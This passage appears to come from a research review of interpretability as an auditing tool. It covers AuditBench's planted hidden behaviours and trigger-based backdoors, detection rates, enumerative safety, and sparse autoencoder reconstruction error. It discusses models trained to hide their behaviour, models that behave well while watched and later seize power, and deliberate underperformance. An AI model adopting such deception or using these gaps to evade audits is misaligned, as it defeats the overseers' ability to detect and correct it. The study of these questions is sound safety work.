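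Kantamneni and colleagues also made the tasks harder, because prior knowledge of meaningful concepts ought to help most when data is poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half the labels. Autoencoder probes gave no average improvement in any of these conditions, and often did worse than ordinary probes when the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for instance in language. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has since argued that such evaluations underrate autoencoders because they mostly use clean labels and familiar data. This objection is weak against these two studies, since one corrupted its labels and both tested unfamiliar data.

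A probe's need for labelled examples matters more. A researcher who wants to detect harmful intent can collect thousands of harmful prompts, but nobody has labelled examples of a mechanism they don't know exists. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it could perform worse than a probe in every comparison of this kind and still be the better tool for discovering something unexpected.

### From planted cases to a detection rate

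Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested discovery without labels in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Some show up in many conversations, such as constant flattery. Others appear only in particular circumstances, such as giving nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and then used one of two methods to train each model to resist confessing. Combining the behaviours and training methods produced 56 models.

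An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model, and most sets added one other tool. In "scaffolded" versions of a tool, a second AI model wrote a varied batch of inputs for the tool.

| Tools available to the agent | Successful runs |
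|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling (writing the start of the model's reply) | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling (having the model write the user's messages) | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion (having the model continue plain text) | 58.0% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped with one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an autoencoder, whose latents for AI governance suggested what to ask about. With scaffolded text completion, it succeeded in 15.

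No tool that read or altered activations helped with the models that praised only Anthropic researchers. One likely reason is that these tools mostly collected activations on generic prompts, and a mechanism that responds to Anthropic researchers may never have run on those prompts. User sampling worked in 14 or 15 runs out of 16, because the models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. The models could do this because their training had included writing such messages. The method might therefore also work on some accidental backdoors, but a careful attacker could train a model not to reveal its trigger this way.

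Better tools may change these results. Natural language autoencoders came out after AuditBench, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents using them outperformed other agents at auditing a deliberately misaligned model. Those agents could succeed without the training data that the winning teams had in the game run by Marks and colleagues. The misalignment was again planted, though, so while the result adds to what auditors can find, it doesn't show how much they miss.

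How much an audit that finds nothing should lower suspicion depends on its detection rate, the probability that it would find a mechanism if the model had one. If an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion of a hidden dangerous behaviour and the audit never raises false alarms, finding nothing lowers the suspicion to about 1.5% at a detection rate of 87%. At a detection rate of 22%, it lowers the suspicion only to about 8%.

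AuditBench includes groups of models that have the same 14 behaviours but were trained differently. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 87% of runs on models that learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it. On models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, the average success rate across tools was 22%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. An auditor who had practised only on the first group would have badly overestimated the chance of success on the second.

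Repeating an audit may not help much either, because the agent's success rate seems to vary widely between behaviours. With chat alone, it identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. If each run had an independent 22% chance of success, 16 runs would find the behaviour 98% of the time. But if 22% is an average over some behaviours the agent finds nearly every time and others it almost never finds, more runs would add little.

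The number of different behaviours therefore matters more than the number of runs or models. Even if a future tool found all 14 behaviours every time, it could still miss up to 19% of behaviours of that sort at 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as the rule of three (which is only approximate for so few cases). This figure also assumes that the 14 are a random sample of the behaviours auditors care about, when they are actually ones that researchers thought of and knew how to plant.

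AuditBench also contains no clean models, and the agent must make ten guesses about each model it audits, so the agent's success rates don't show how often it would wrongly flag a clean model. In a real audit, someone would have to decide which of the ten guesses, if any, was true.

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find by examining a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant them alters a small, interpretable part of the model's representations, while behaviours that develop in ordinary training might be spread more widely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates interpretability tools in a similar way, also leaves open whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. The ranking of tools can change with the type of behaviour. Conversation-based tools did best on AuditBench, but in a game that Taylor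 and colleagues (2025) ran, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

Testing auditors on dangerous behaviours that developed naturally would be more informative, but researchers can only use the ones somebody has already found. Those are likely to have visible symptoms or common triggers, so the detection rate measured on them would probably still be higher than the rate for mechanisms nobody has noticed.

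## The proposal to prove safety by listing every feature

An auditor who searches a model for hidden behaviours cannot be sure of finding them all. Researchers would not have this problem if they could list and check everything the model represents. Enumerative safety is the proposal to base safety claims on such a check, covering all of the model's features and the circuits they join. It is the best-known account of how interpretability could support a claim that a model has no dangerous mechanisms.

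### Where the proposal comes from

Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone, but it was unclear how to show this. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), they argued that a complete list of features would provide a "universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". A universal quantifier is the "for every" in a statement such as "for every feature in this model, the feature does not cause sabotage". With a complete list, researchers could test such a statement one feature at a time. They might also find "unknown unknowns", because they could read the whole list without knowing in advance what to look for.

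The name "enumerative safety" seems to come from Neel Nanda, who defined it that December in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* and described the idea as ambitious. Elhage and colleagues did not call it that, but later work credits them with the idea under Nanda's name. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), for example, calls it "an ambitious dream" and presents autoencoders as a step towards it.

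The proposal's supporters have been frank about how uncertain it is. Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, called it a "vague, highly speculative idea" in 2023 and said it had a significant chance of failing. Nanda has since moved away from it, explaining in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that the Google DeepMind team now prefers work it can test on today's models to the pursuit of complete understanding. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarised the change as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

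### What would have to be true

The argument needs four premises:

1. The model's computation breaks down into features and the connections among them.
2. Researchers can list all of these features.
3. They can label each feature correctly for every input the model could receive.
4. Any dangerous behaviour would show up in the listed features or in the circuits they form.

If all four hold, and researchers check everything and find nothing dangerous, the model has no dangerous mechanism. If any of them fails, a sabotage mechanism could go undetected. It might use computation that isn't made of features, or a feature missing from the list. It might depend on a feature whose label is right on all but a few inputs, or on a circuit that nobody recognises as sabotage.

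Evan Hubinger, who led the work on sleeper agents, uses "worst-case transparency" to mean the ability to tell whether a mechanism exists anywhere in a model. Listing every feature is one possible way to achieve it. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reports that Hubinger ranked interpretability tools on eight levels, of which only the top two offer any way to deal with deceptive models. Segerie thought the field had reached the second-lowest level.

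Features are appealing because they reduce how much people have to inspect. A layer with 1,000 features that can each be on or off has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, far more than anyone could check. But if people can understand each feature independently of the others, 1,000 labels are enough to describe every state.

In a network without superposition, researchers could list the features by listing the neurons. With superposition, finding some features doesn't make the rest easier to find. In the earlier example of three arrows in two dimensions, suppose a researcher identifies feature A and removes its direction to see B and C more clearly. B and C now lie on a single line and point in opposite directions. When they occur together, they cancel out completely, although the original network could read each at half strength.

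Elhage and colleagues saw three ways round this: train models without superposition, find the overlapping directions afterwards, or reduce superposition in training and then find what remains. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had already tried to reduce superposition by changing neurons so that strong activations suppress weak ones. The share of neurons for which a person could quickly suggest a meaning rose from 35% to 60%, but the models performed like ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a step that rescales activations restored performance, apparently because it let overlapping features through as small activations. The researchers warned that someone who looked only at the interpretable neurons could wrongly think they had understood all the features.

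Most later work has tried to find the directions afterwards. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), from the AI company Conjecture, tested this on artificial activations made by adding together known features, with twice as many features as dimensions. A sparse autoencoder recovered almost all the features, even when its dictionary was several times larger than necessary.

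Nobody knows the true features of a real model, or even how many there are. The Conjecture researchers suggested comparing dictionaries of different sizes. Since a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, agreement would suggest that the dictionaries had found the true features. Their results from autoencoders on a small language model differed too much from those on artificial data to show whether the autoencoders had found the true features. Agreement between dictionaries would also be weak evidence about a sabotage feature, since both could miss a feature that never occurred in their training data.

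### A model that represents deception

Even a complete list of features would not settle whether a model is safe, a difficulty Elhage and colleagues describe in a footnote. The list would make it easy to check whether a model has a feature for deception, but a capable model almost certainly has one, because it must represent how people deceive each other to follow the plot of a spy novel or warn a user about a fake invoice.

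Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest the subtler claim that the deception features "do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z". They don't specify these circuits. One candidate is the circuit that produces a coding model's reports to the user about its own work. Deception features could then contribute to a character in a story or a warning about an invoice, but not to a report that all the tests passed.

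To check this claim, researchers would have to find every deception feature, including specialised ones for flattering a manager or concealing a bug. They would then have to find the whole reporting circuit, including any alternative routes like the shortcut in the Dallas example. Finally, they would have to show that no deception feature influences the reporting circuit on any input.

As stated, the claim is also too strict. An honest model needs its deception features to answer a user who asks whether its last report was misleading. Researchers would have to distinguish a circuit used to reason about deception from one used to deceive, and they can't do that from the list of features alone.

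Checking circuits also brings back some of the complexity that features were supposed to remove. A list of n features contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and about nᵏ/k! groups of k features when k is small. The table shows how the number of groups grows with k for 30 million features, as many as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Features in each group | Number of groups | Time to check them at a billion per second |
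|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁷ | 0.03 seconds |
| 2 | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 5 days |
| 3 | 4.5 × 10²¹ | 140,000 years |
| 4 | 3.4 × 10²⁸ | 1 trillion years |

Doubling the number of features on the list would multiply the number of possible groups of four by about 16.

Most features probably have little effect on each other, so researchers would not need to check every group. They could start from the deception features and follow only the strong connections. Even then, if each feature strongly affects 100 others, one step from a deception feature leads to 100 features, two steps to as many as 10,000, and three to as many as a million. Four steps could lead to 100 million, more than the whole list. Some path from deception to the reporting circuit would almost certainly exist, so researchers would have to show that it does nothing harmful.

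They couldn't safely ignore the weak connections either. When features overlap, each one slightly disturbs the readings of others. An attacker can choose an input that makes many of these small disturbances push in the same direction, so that 10,000 influences of 0.001 add up to 10. When Elhage and colleagues tested this on their small networks, with attacks limited to a tenth of the average input's size, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. "Does not participate" would therefore have to mean that the total influence stays below some limit on every input.

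Restricting the inputs makes networks look simpler than they are. In the small networks, features that often occurred together tended to have directions at right angles, so they didn't interfere with each other. A researcher who studied a network only on legal contracts, for example, might find a clean set of features and understand them well. Elhage and colleagues warned that understanding a network on a narrow range of inputs is not enough for safety, which requires an account that also holds for inputs unlike any in the training data.

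### Whether everything is a feature

Critics call one version of the first premise the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that a model represents everything it uses in its computation as directions, and that people can understand the meaning of each direction on its own. The success of sparse autoencoders supports only the weaker hypothesis that models represent many things this way.

A system can behave as if it followed a rule without representing the rule anywhere. A chess program may choose a move because it has searched millions of continuations. It represents the positions and their scores, but it may have no internal variable for the reason a commentator would give for the move.

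Something similar could happen with deception. Suppose developers train an AI sales assistant on customer ratings. It learns to match the customer's mood, to keep answers short by leaving out exceptions, and to mention good news first. Together these habits regularly mislead customers about what they are buying. A researcher could find a feature for each habit but none for an intention to mislead, because the model has no such intention.

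Other parts of a computation may be explicit but have no meaning outside it. A computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a count of 7 means nothing to someone who doesn't know what the program is repeating. If a language model has similar internal variables, researchers who label features by reading the text that activates them would probably find these baffling. They would need to understand the circuit before labeling the feature, whereas enumerative safety usually assumes that the features are labeled first.

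A longer list doesn't necessarily solve these problems, because a larger autoencoder can learn more combinations like the giraffe in Bushnaq's example. If a model represents 20 languages and 500 topics separately, it needs only 520 features, but the autoencoder might learn up to 10,000 combinations such as "cooking in French". At the extreme, it could learn one latent for each recorded activation and rebuild them all perfectly without explaining anything about how the model works.

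These objections are much weaker against claims that a particular feature exists. If a model represents an intention to deceive, researchers may be able to find that representation even though some of the model's other computation isn't represented by features. The strong hypothesis may also be close enough to the truth for elaborate schemes, because a model that deceives someone over many steps probably has to keep track of what that person knows. It is less plausible for bad habits like the sales assistant's. Researchers could also list all the neurons or weights instead of the features, because neurons and weights are at least easy to count.

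### Labels that hold on every input

In one of their small networks, Elhage and colleagues found neurons that responded strongly to one feature and weakly to several others. They noted that researchers had seen the same pattern in language models. Researchers usually label a neuron from the examples that activate it most strongly, so they would miss the other features.

The features that matter most for safety may have hardly any examples. Roger Grosse sketched a safety argument that relies on finding features of "high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan. Developers would withdraw the model if these features were active more than a handful of times in use. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find them, since automatic labelling requires examples of a feature being active, and these features would almost never be active in ordinary use.

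Researchers could try to produce examples by asking the model to plan something harmful in a story. But a feature active during such a story might represent fictional villains, while the feature for the model's own plans might stay inactive. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know what each one does in a circuit, so a reliable label again depends on circuit analysis that was supposed to come later.

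### Whether danger shows up in the parts

Segerie considers enumerative safety "doomed from the start", mainly because a feature isn't dangerous or safe in itself. An image model with a feature that responds to guns might be dangerous, or it might just be able to recognise a gun. Segerie compares features to atoms, because knowing which atoms a molecule contains is a poor guide to whether the molecule is dangerous.

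The footnote on deception already covers this because it includes checking what the features connect to. A gun feature that triggers a warning has different connections from one that helps to aim a weapon. Segerie regards the version based on circuits as the same plan reworded and doesn't think it will produce useful results. Circuits could in principle distinguish the two gun features, but this would require the much larger search described above.

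Segerie also argues that the dangerous properties of models are broad abilities, such as hacking or situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. Situational awareness might rely on features for the date, the model's location and what its users need. These features all have ordinary uses, so removing them would make the model less useful. An auditor could learn from the list that the model has the ability, but testing the model would be easier. The list would help more with sabotage that depends on a trigger, which tests are likely to miss.

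Some dangers also depend on what is outside the model. One of Segerie's examples is a system that looks up recipes in a book and follows them. Researchers could understand every circuit for reading and following recipes and still not know whether the system will do harm, because that depends on what is in the book. The same is largely true of a language model that searches the web and follows instructions it finds there.

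Hubinger, whom Segerie quotes, makes a related argument. A robot that cleans a factory doesn't need a plan for what to do in a jungle. Likewise, a model that would seize power if it could might have no plan for doing so until it sees an opportunity. In the meantime, it might behave well because it reasons that this is a good strategy when someone is watching. Researchers who looked for a plot inside such a model would find none, since the model would use its general planning ability to form one later.

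This is a serious problem for the fourth premise. Researchers would have to show that no situation could lead the model's general reasoning to a harmful plan, and they can't show this by checking that the model contains no such plan today. They might still use the listed features to monitor the model as it runs and stop it when it starts to form one. That would be a useful safeguard, but it would depend on catching the plan in time, whereas enumerative safety is meant to establish beforehand that the model will never form such a plan.

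Segerie adds that researchers have tried automatic labelling on vision models for years without changing how anyone makes those models safer in practice. This is weaker evidence against the proposal, because the researchers could not describe most of the neurons simply and so never had the complete and accurate list that enumerative safety requires.

### Feature families

A complete list might also be too long for anyone to use. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues noted that even if teams of contractors labelled all of GPT-3's millions of neurons, people would still not understand the "global picture" without some further structure that summarised the labels.

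Olah mainly hopes to find such structure in feature families, groups of similar features that differ in some variable. The curve neurons in InceptionV1 are one family. The circuits that detect curves at different angles are roughly rotated copies of each other, so someone who understands one largely understands the others. Elhage and colleagues report that such symmetries can make vision circuits up to 50 times simpler.

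Language models seem to have families of features too. Many early neurons in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied respond to a particular token in a particular language, such as "die" in German. The feature that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add numbers ending in 6 and 9 may belong to a family with a member for each pair of final digits. If so, a researcher could replace up to 100 entries in the list with a single rule.

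If grouping features into families made a list of 30 million features 50 times shorter, 600,000 entries would remain. Reading them at one a minute would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, compared with 250 years for the original list. The number of pairs would fall by a factor of 2,500. But the fiftyfold figure comes from vision models, where rotation provides an obvious symmetry, and nobody knows whether a similar reduction is possible across all the features of a language model.

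Olah also hopes that families belong to larger structures, as organs belong to a body. In vision models built with separate branches, related neurons tend to be in the same branch. A small experiment found signs of similar organisation in the weights of a model without branches. If related features are generally more strongly connected to each other than to the rest, researchers could use the weights to sort a huge list of features into regions. Superposition may obscure this organisation, so they would probably have to separate the features first.

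These structures would help a lot with typical-case understanding. To rule out dangerous mechanisms, researchers would also have to know that every member of a family fits the pattern. If the neuron for "die" in German also responds to a certain customer's name, a description of the family will leave that out. A computer could compare each member's weights with the pattern, but trained networks are irregular, so it would find small differences nearly everywhere, and someone would have to decide which ones mattered.

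A planted sabotage feature might not belong to any family of features, which could make it easier to find. Researchers could set aside the features that fit a pattern and examine the rest. This becomes harder the more features remain, and there may be many, because a model also learns a vast number of isolated facts whose features may look just as unusual as the one for sabotage.

AI systems could read lists that are too long for people, and Olah accepts that interpretability may come to depend on this. Olah would still prefer an analysis that humans can do themselves, because otherwise people would have to trust one AI system to judge the safety of another. There may be ways to manage this problem, but Olah suspects that many of them would make interpretability likely to fail in the same situations as other safety methods. For example, if developers use one AI system both to read the list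 and to monitor the model's behaviour, a flaw in that system could make both checks miss the same mechanism.

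## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to list a model's features, but these autoencoders never reconstruct a large model's activations exactly. The term "dark matter" can refer either to the unexplained remainder, which is the difference between an activation and its reconstruction, or to unextracted rare features, which exist in the model but occur too seldom for an autoencoder to learn. This section covers the unexplained remainder, which can be small even if many rare features are missing.

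Figures for how much sparse autoencoders leave unexplained are hard to compare. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists several quantities that researchers have published as "dark matter" and warns against treating them as interchangeable estimates.

### How an autoencoder rebuilds an activation

Let x be an activation. The encoder turns it into a list z, which gives the strength of each latent, and the decoder turns z into a reconstruction x̂:

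z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here c is a fixed offset, close to the average activation. Each row of the matrix E is a direction along which one latent measures x, and b sets how large that measurement must be before the latent becomes active. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

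‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared length of the remainder. The second is the sum of the latents' strengths, multiplied by a constant λ. This second term discourages the autoencoder from using many latents at once. Without some such limit, the autoencoder could copy the activation without explaining it.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) drops the second term, partly because that term pushes every strength towards zero. Its "TopK" autoencoders keep the k largest strengths and set the others to zero.

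Researchers describe a trained autoencoder mainly by three numbers. L0, its sparsity, is the average number of latents active on a token, so a TopK autoencoder has an L0 of k. The fraction of variance unexplained is

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. Because FVU compares squared lengths, the remainder is longer than the figure suggests. At an FVU of 0.15, it is typically about 39% as long as the activation's distance from the average (√0.15 ≈ 0.39). The loss increase is how much worse the model predicts text when it runs on x̂ instead of x.

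A sparse autoencoder can leave a remainder even when its dictionary is right. In the earlier example, the arrows for features A, B and C point to the corners of a triangle. Suppose an autoencoder has learned all three arrows exactly. When A and B occur together at full strength, the encoder assigns each a strength of ½, so the decoder returns a point only half as far from the centre as the original. This leaves a quarter of the squared length unexplained. The error comes from the strengths the encoder assigned, since strengths of 1 and 1 would have rebuilt the point perfectly.

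### The scaling law and its floor

Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder, the one Bushnaq discussed, had 16 million latents. They trained it on 40 billion tokens of activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Like Bushnaq, they report that replacing those activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions worsens GPT-4's predictions as much as cutting its training compute by nine-tenths.

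On a more common scale, the same autoencoder scored 98.2%. That scale compares the loss added by the autoencoder's reconstruction with the loss added by setting the activation to zero, which ruins the model's predictions. If zeroing added 10 units of loss, a reconstruction that scored 98.2% would still add 0.18. Gao and colleagues preferred to report the increase as an equivalent reduction in computing power, because even very poor reconstructions score well when compared with zeroing.

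They also trained many autoencoders of different sizes until further training stopped helping, and fitted a formula to the results. For n latents with k active, it has the form

FVU = A(k) × n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider, but B(k) does not depend on width. Gao and colleagues had not been sure that there should be such a constant, but including it made the fit substantially better. With their coefficients and 64 active latents, the formula is about 1.79 × n^(−0.192) + 0.188. It gives these values, of which those for the larger dictionaries are extrapolations:

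| Latents | Predicted FVU | Share due to the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 33 thousand | 0.43 | 43% |
| 1 million | 0.31 | 60% |
| 17 million | 0.26 | 72% |
| 1 billion | 0.22 | 85% |

Halving the part of the error that shrinks as latents are added takes about 37 times as many latents. Making more latents active lowers the constant only slowly, and it is still about 0.17 with 256 active. The formula applies only when k, the number of active latents, is small, because an autoencoder can trivially rebuild the activation when k is close to the activation's number of dimensions.

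The constant cannot hold at unlimited width because, as Gao and colleagues note, an infinitely wide autoencoder could have a latent for every possible direction and rebuild everything with one active latent. The constant is better understood as describing the widths people can train, over which improvement slows down more than a simple power law would predict.

Gao and colleagues suggested that a possible cause is that activations contain some components with little structure, or even plain noise. They trained autoencoders on random noise with 768 dimensions, the same number as GPT-2 small's activations. Doubling the dictionary size reduced the error by only about 3%, compared with about a sixth on the real activations. The error on a mixture of structure and noise would therefore fall quickly at first and then more slowly. They also found that larger language models need larger autoencoders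 to reach the same error, and that the error for these models falls more slowly as the dictionary grows.

### Linear and nonlinear error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the part of a model's activations that sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct. They used 329 published autoencoders for three open models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and discarded the first 200 tokens of each, because autoencoders reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

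One set of regressions predicted the squared length of the remainder from the original activation and explained 70 to 95% of the variance in that length. Another set predicted the remainder vector itself and explained 15 to 72% of its variance. An autoencoder therefore consistently misses certain directions, and a linear formula can recover much of what it misses.

The regression seems to do more than lengthen reconstructions that are too short. The autoencoders' reconstructions for the Gemma models were about 10% too short, but if the regression only corrected for this, the predicted remainder would point the same way as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The actual value was about 0.5.

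Engels and colleagues split what a sparse autoencoder leaves unexplained into three parts. Nonlinear error is the part that a linear regression on the activation cannot predict. Absent features are the part that disappears as larger dictionaries learn more features. Linear error is the rest of what the regression can predict, and some of it would remain even with very large dictionaries if the measured trends continue.

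For example, suppose an autoencoder has an FVU of 0.30 and the regression predicts half of the remainder. Adding the prediction to the reconstruction leaves about 0.15 unexplained, which is the nonlinear error. A wider autoencoder with the same number of active latents might reach an FVU of 0.25. If its nonlinear error is still 0.15, the predictable part falls from 0.15 to 0.10, or from 50% of the remainder to 40%.

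Engels and colleagues found this pattern in the middle layers of both Gemma models. As width grew at a fixed sparsity, the remainder shrank and the regression predicted a smaller share of it, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. If this continued, no increase in width would bring the example's FVU below 0.15. The pattern is less clear at the other layers they checked, where nonlinear error fell somewhat as width grew. Nonlinear error also fell when more latents were active.

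Wider autoencoders tended to fail on the same tokens as narrower ones. Engels and colleagues compared pairs of autoencoders on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, multiplying the narrower one's error on every token by the same constant to predict the wider one's error. The predictions matched well, but less so when the difference in width was larger.

### Where nonlinear error comes from

Engels and colleagues propose three sources for the remainder: features missing from the dictionary, parts of the activation that may be dense, meaning that no small set of directions can describe them, and errors the autoencoder introduces, such as the wrong strengths for A and B. They suspect that nonlinear error comes mostly from the autoencoder's mistakes. If so, much of the supposed floor is a defect of the tool rather than hidden structure in the model.

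To check whether their regressions could tell dense structure apart from the autoencoder's mistakes, they needed activations whose true features they knew. They treated an autoencoder's reconstructions as real activations and passed them through the autoencoder again with some latents switched off. Noise added to the input stood in for dense structure, and noise added to the output stood in for the autoencoder's mistakes. Their estimates of the two had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts added. However, the method failed on artificial activations made from random vectors. It seems to work only when the features have a realistic arrangement, and nobody knows the true arrangement in a language model.

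They also trained new autoencoders on the two kinds of error separately. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, while the one trained on linearly predictable error left 54%. The latents from nonlinear error were also about five percentage points less interpretable. This fits the idea that nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features, but the differences are small, and the autoencoder still explained about 40% of the nonlinear error.

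Nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either kind of error back to the reconstruction, the model recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to how much they had added. This result doesn't show where the error comes from, because restoring a missing feature and correcting a feature's strength would both improve performance.

If the error came mainly from wrong feature strengths, choosing better ones should reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with a slower procedure that searches for good strengths on each token. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but nonlinear error hardly changed. They had more success with autoencoders trained on the components that feed into the layer. The reconstructions from these autoencoders predicted 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error, but no more than about 10% of the total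 error.

A dictionary can also be trained on one kind of text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared autoencoders trained for clinical text with the general-purpose ones for Gemma 2 9B. The clinical autoencoders left a smaller remainder, and less of it was linearly predictable. This supports the view that the linearly predictable part consists largely of features a general dictionary has no room for. Specializing is less helpful for ruling out a dangerous mechanism, because the mechanism might respond to something outside the chosen domain.

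### Whether the errors do unusual damage

In 2024, the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee compared replacing a model's activation with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction to moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. The reconstruction damaged the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much, so Gurnee called the reconstruction errors pathological. They seemed to remove something especially important to those predictions.

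Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, and later Daniel Lee and Heimersheim, replied with a different comparison, as Engels and colleagues summarise. They moved the activation in the direction of the difference between two real activations. Against this baseline, the reconstructions no longer did unusual damage. A likely reason is that most random directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions correspond to little that the model represents, whereas the difference between two real activations is made of things it does represent.

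The replies argue convincingly that autoencoder errors are not unusually harmful for their size. Their evidence also makes it harder to dismiss the errors as noise that doesn't affect the model's output, because the errors do about as much damage as a step of the same length towards a different real activation.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* examines how Gemma 2 2B makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause, as in "the keys that the man holds are". Removing from the circuit the error terms, which are the part of the activations that the autoencoders fail to reconstruct, eliminated the model's performance on this task. Either the error terms contained part of the circuit, or removing them disrupted the model by pushing its activations outside their normal range. Restoring the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately would help distinguish these explanations.

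### Error nodes in attribution graphs

The method behind the Dallas and *Polymer* examples explicitly records what its features fail to capture. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how these features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to predict what the MLP layers will add to the residual stream. For each prompt, the method adds the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs back as "error nodes". The corrected replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

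An attribution graph shows how the prompt's tokens, active features and error nodes influence other features and the output. An error node affects later nodes, but the graph doesn't show what influences it, and researchers can't interpret it.

The error nodes make large corrections. On an 18-layer research model, a transcoder with 10 million features had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 active per token. Without error nodes, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, all of which the original had completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

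Ameisen and colleagues also measured how much of each graph the features account for. On the 18-layer model, the average completeness score was 0.80, so about four-fifths of the influence on the important nodes came from features or tokens and the rest from error nodes. The replacement score, which counts only the influence on the output that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt, was lower, at 0.61.

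The replacement score is lower because the gaps at each step compound. The average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps, so if each step keeps 80% of the influence, about 60% remains at the end (0.8^2.3 ≈ 0.60). With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the paths averaged 3.7 steps. The same calculation gives 0.40, close to the measured 0.37. A long chain of reasoning would presumably be even harder to trace to its origin.

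The averages don't show how much is left unexplained on some prompts. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what had activated the refusal features. They think the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. Someone trying to trigger a hidden mechanism might well use a prompt like this.

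When a dictionary lacks a feature for a concept, researchers can also wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent that concept. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often chooses a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. They found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned the rhymes in the other poems, or the transcoder may have had no features for the planned words. An auditor who found no feature for planned sabotage would face the same ambiguity.

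Some gaps don't produce error nodes. The method copies the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, without explaining them. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text following "(b)" but left out how the model identified 1945 as the right choice. The completeness score doesn't count this omission.

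These limits help explain why Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method is still useful for showing that a mechanism exists. Neuronpedia, an interpretability platform, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and Goodfire.

### Dense latents and one dominant direction

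Since 2025, researchers have looked more closely at the parts of an activation that a sparse dictionary handles badly. One sign of the problem is that many latents are active on a large share of tokens, although the method is meant to find features that are usually absent. Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that these dense latents reflect something real in the model. They found that the latents tend to form pairs pointing in opposite directions. This makes sense if the model stores a quantity that can be positive or negative. A latent's strength can't go below zero, so the autoencoder needs one latent for each sign.

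If part of an activation is dense, the autoencoder could handle that part separately. Engels and colleagues suggested this, and Deng, Jin and colleagues tried it in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* by adding a small linear channel alongside the sparse dictionary. Such a channel may make the latents cleaner, but whatever passes through it counts as reconstructed even though nobody has labelled it. A lower FVU would therefore not mean that researchers understand more of the model.

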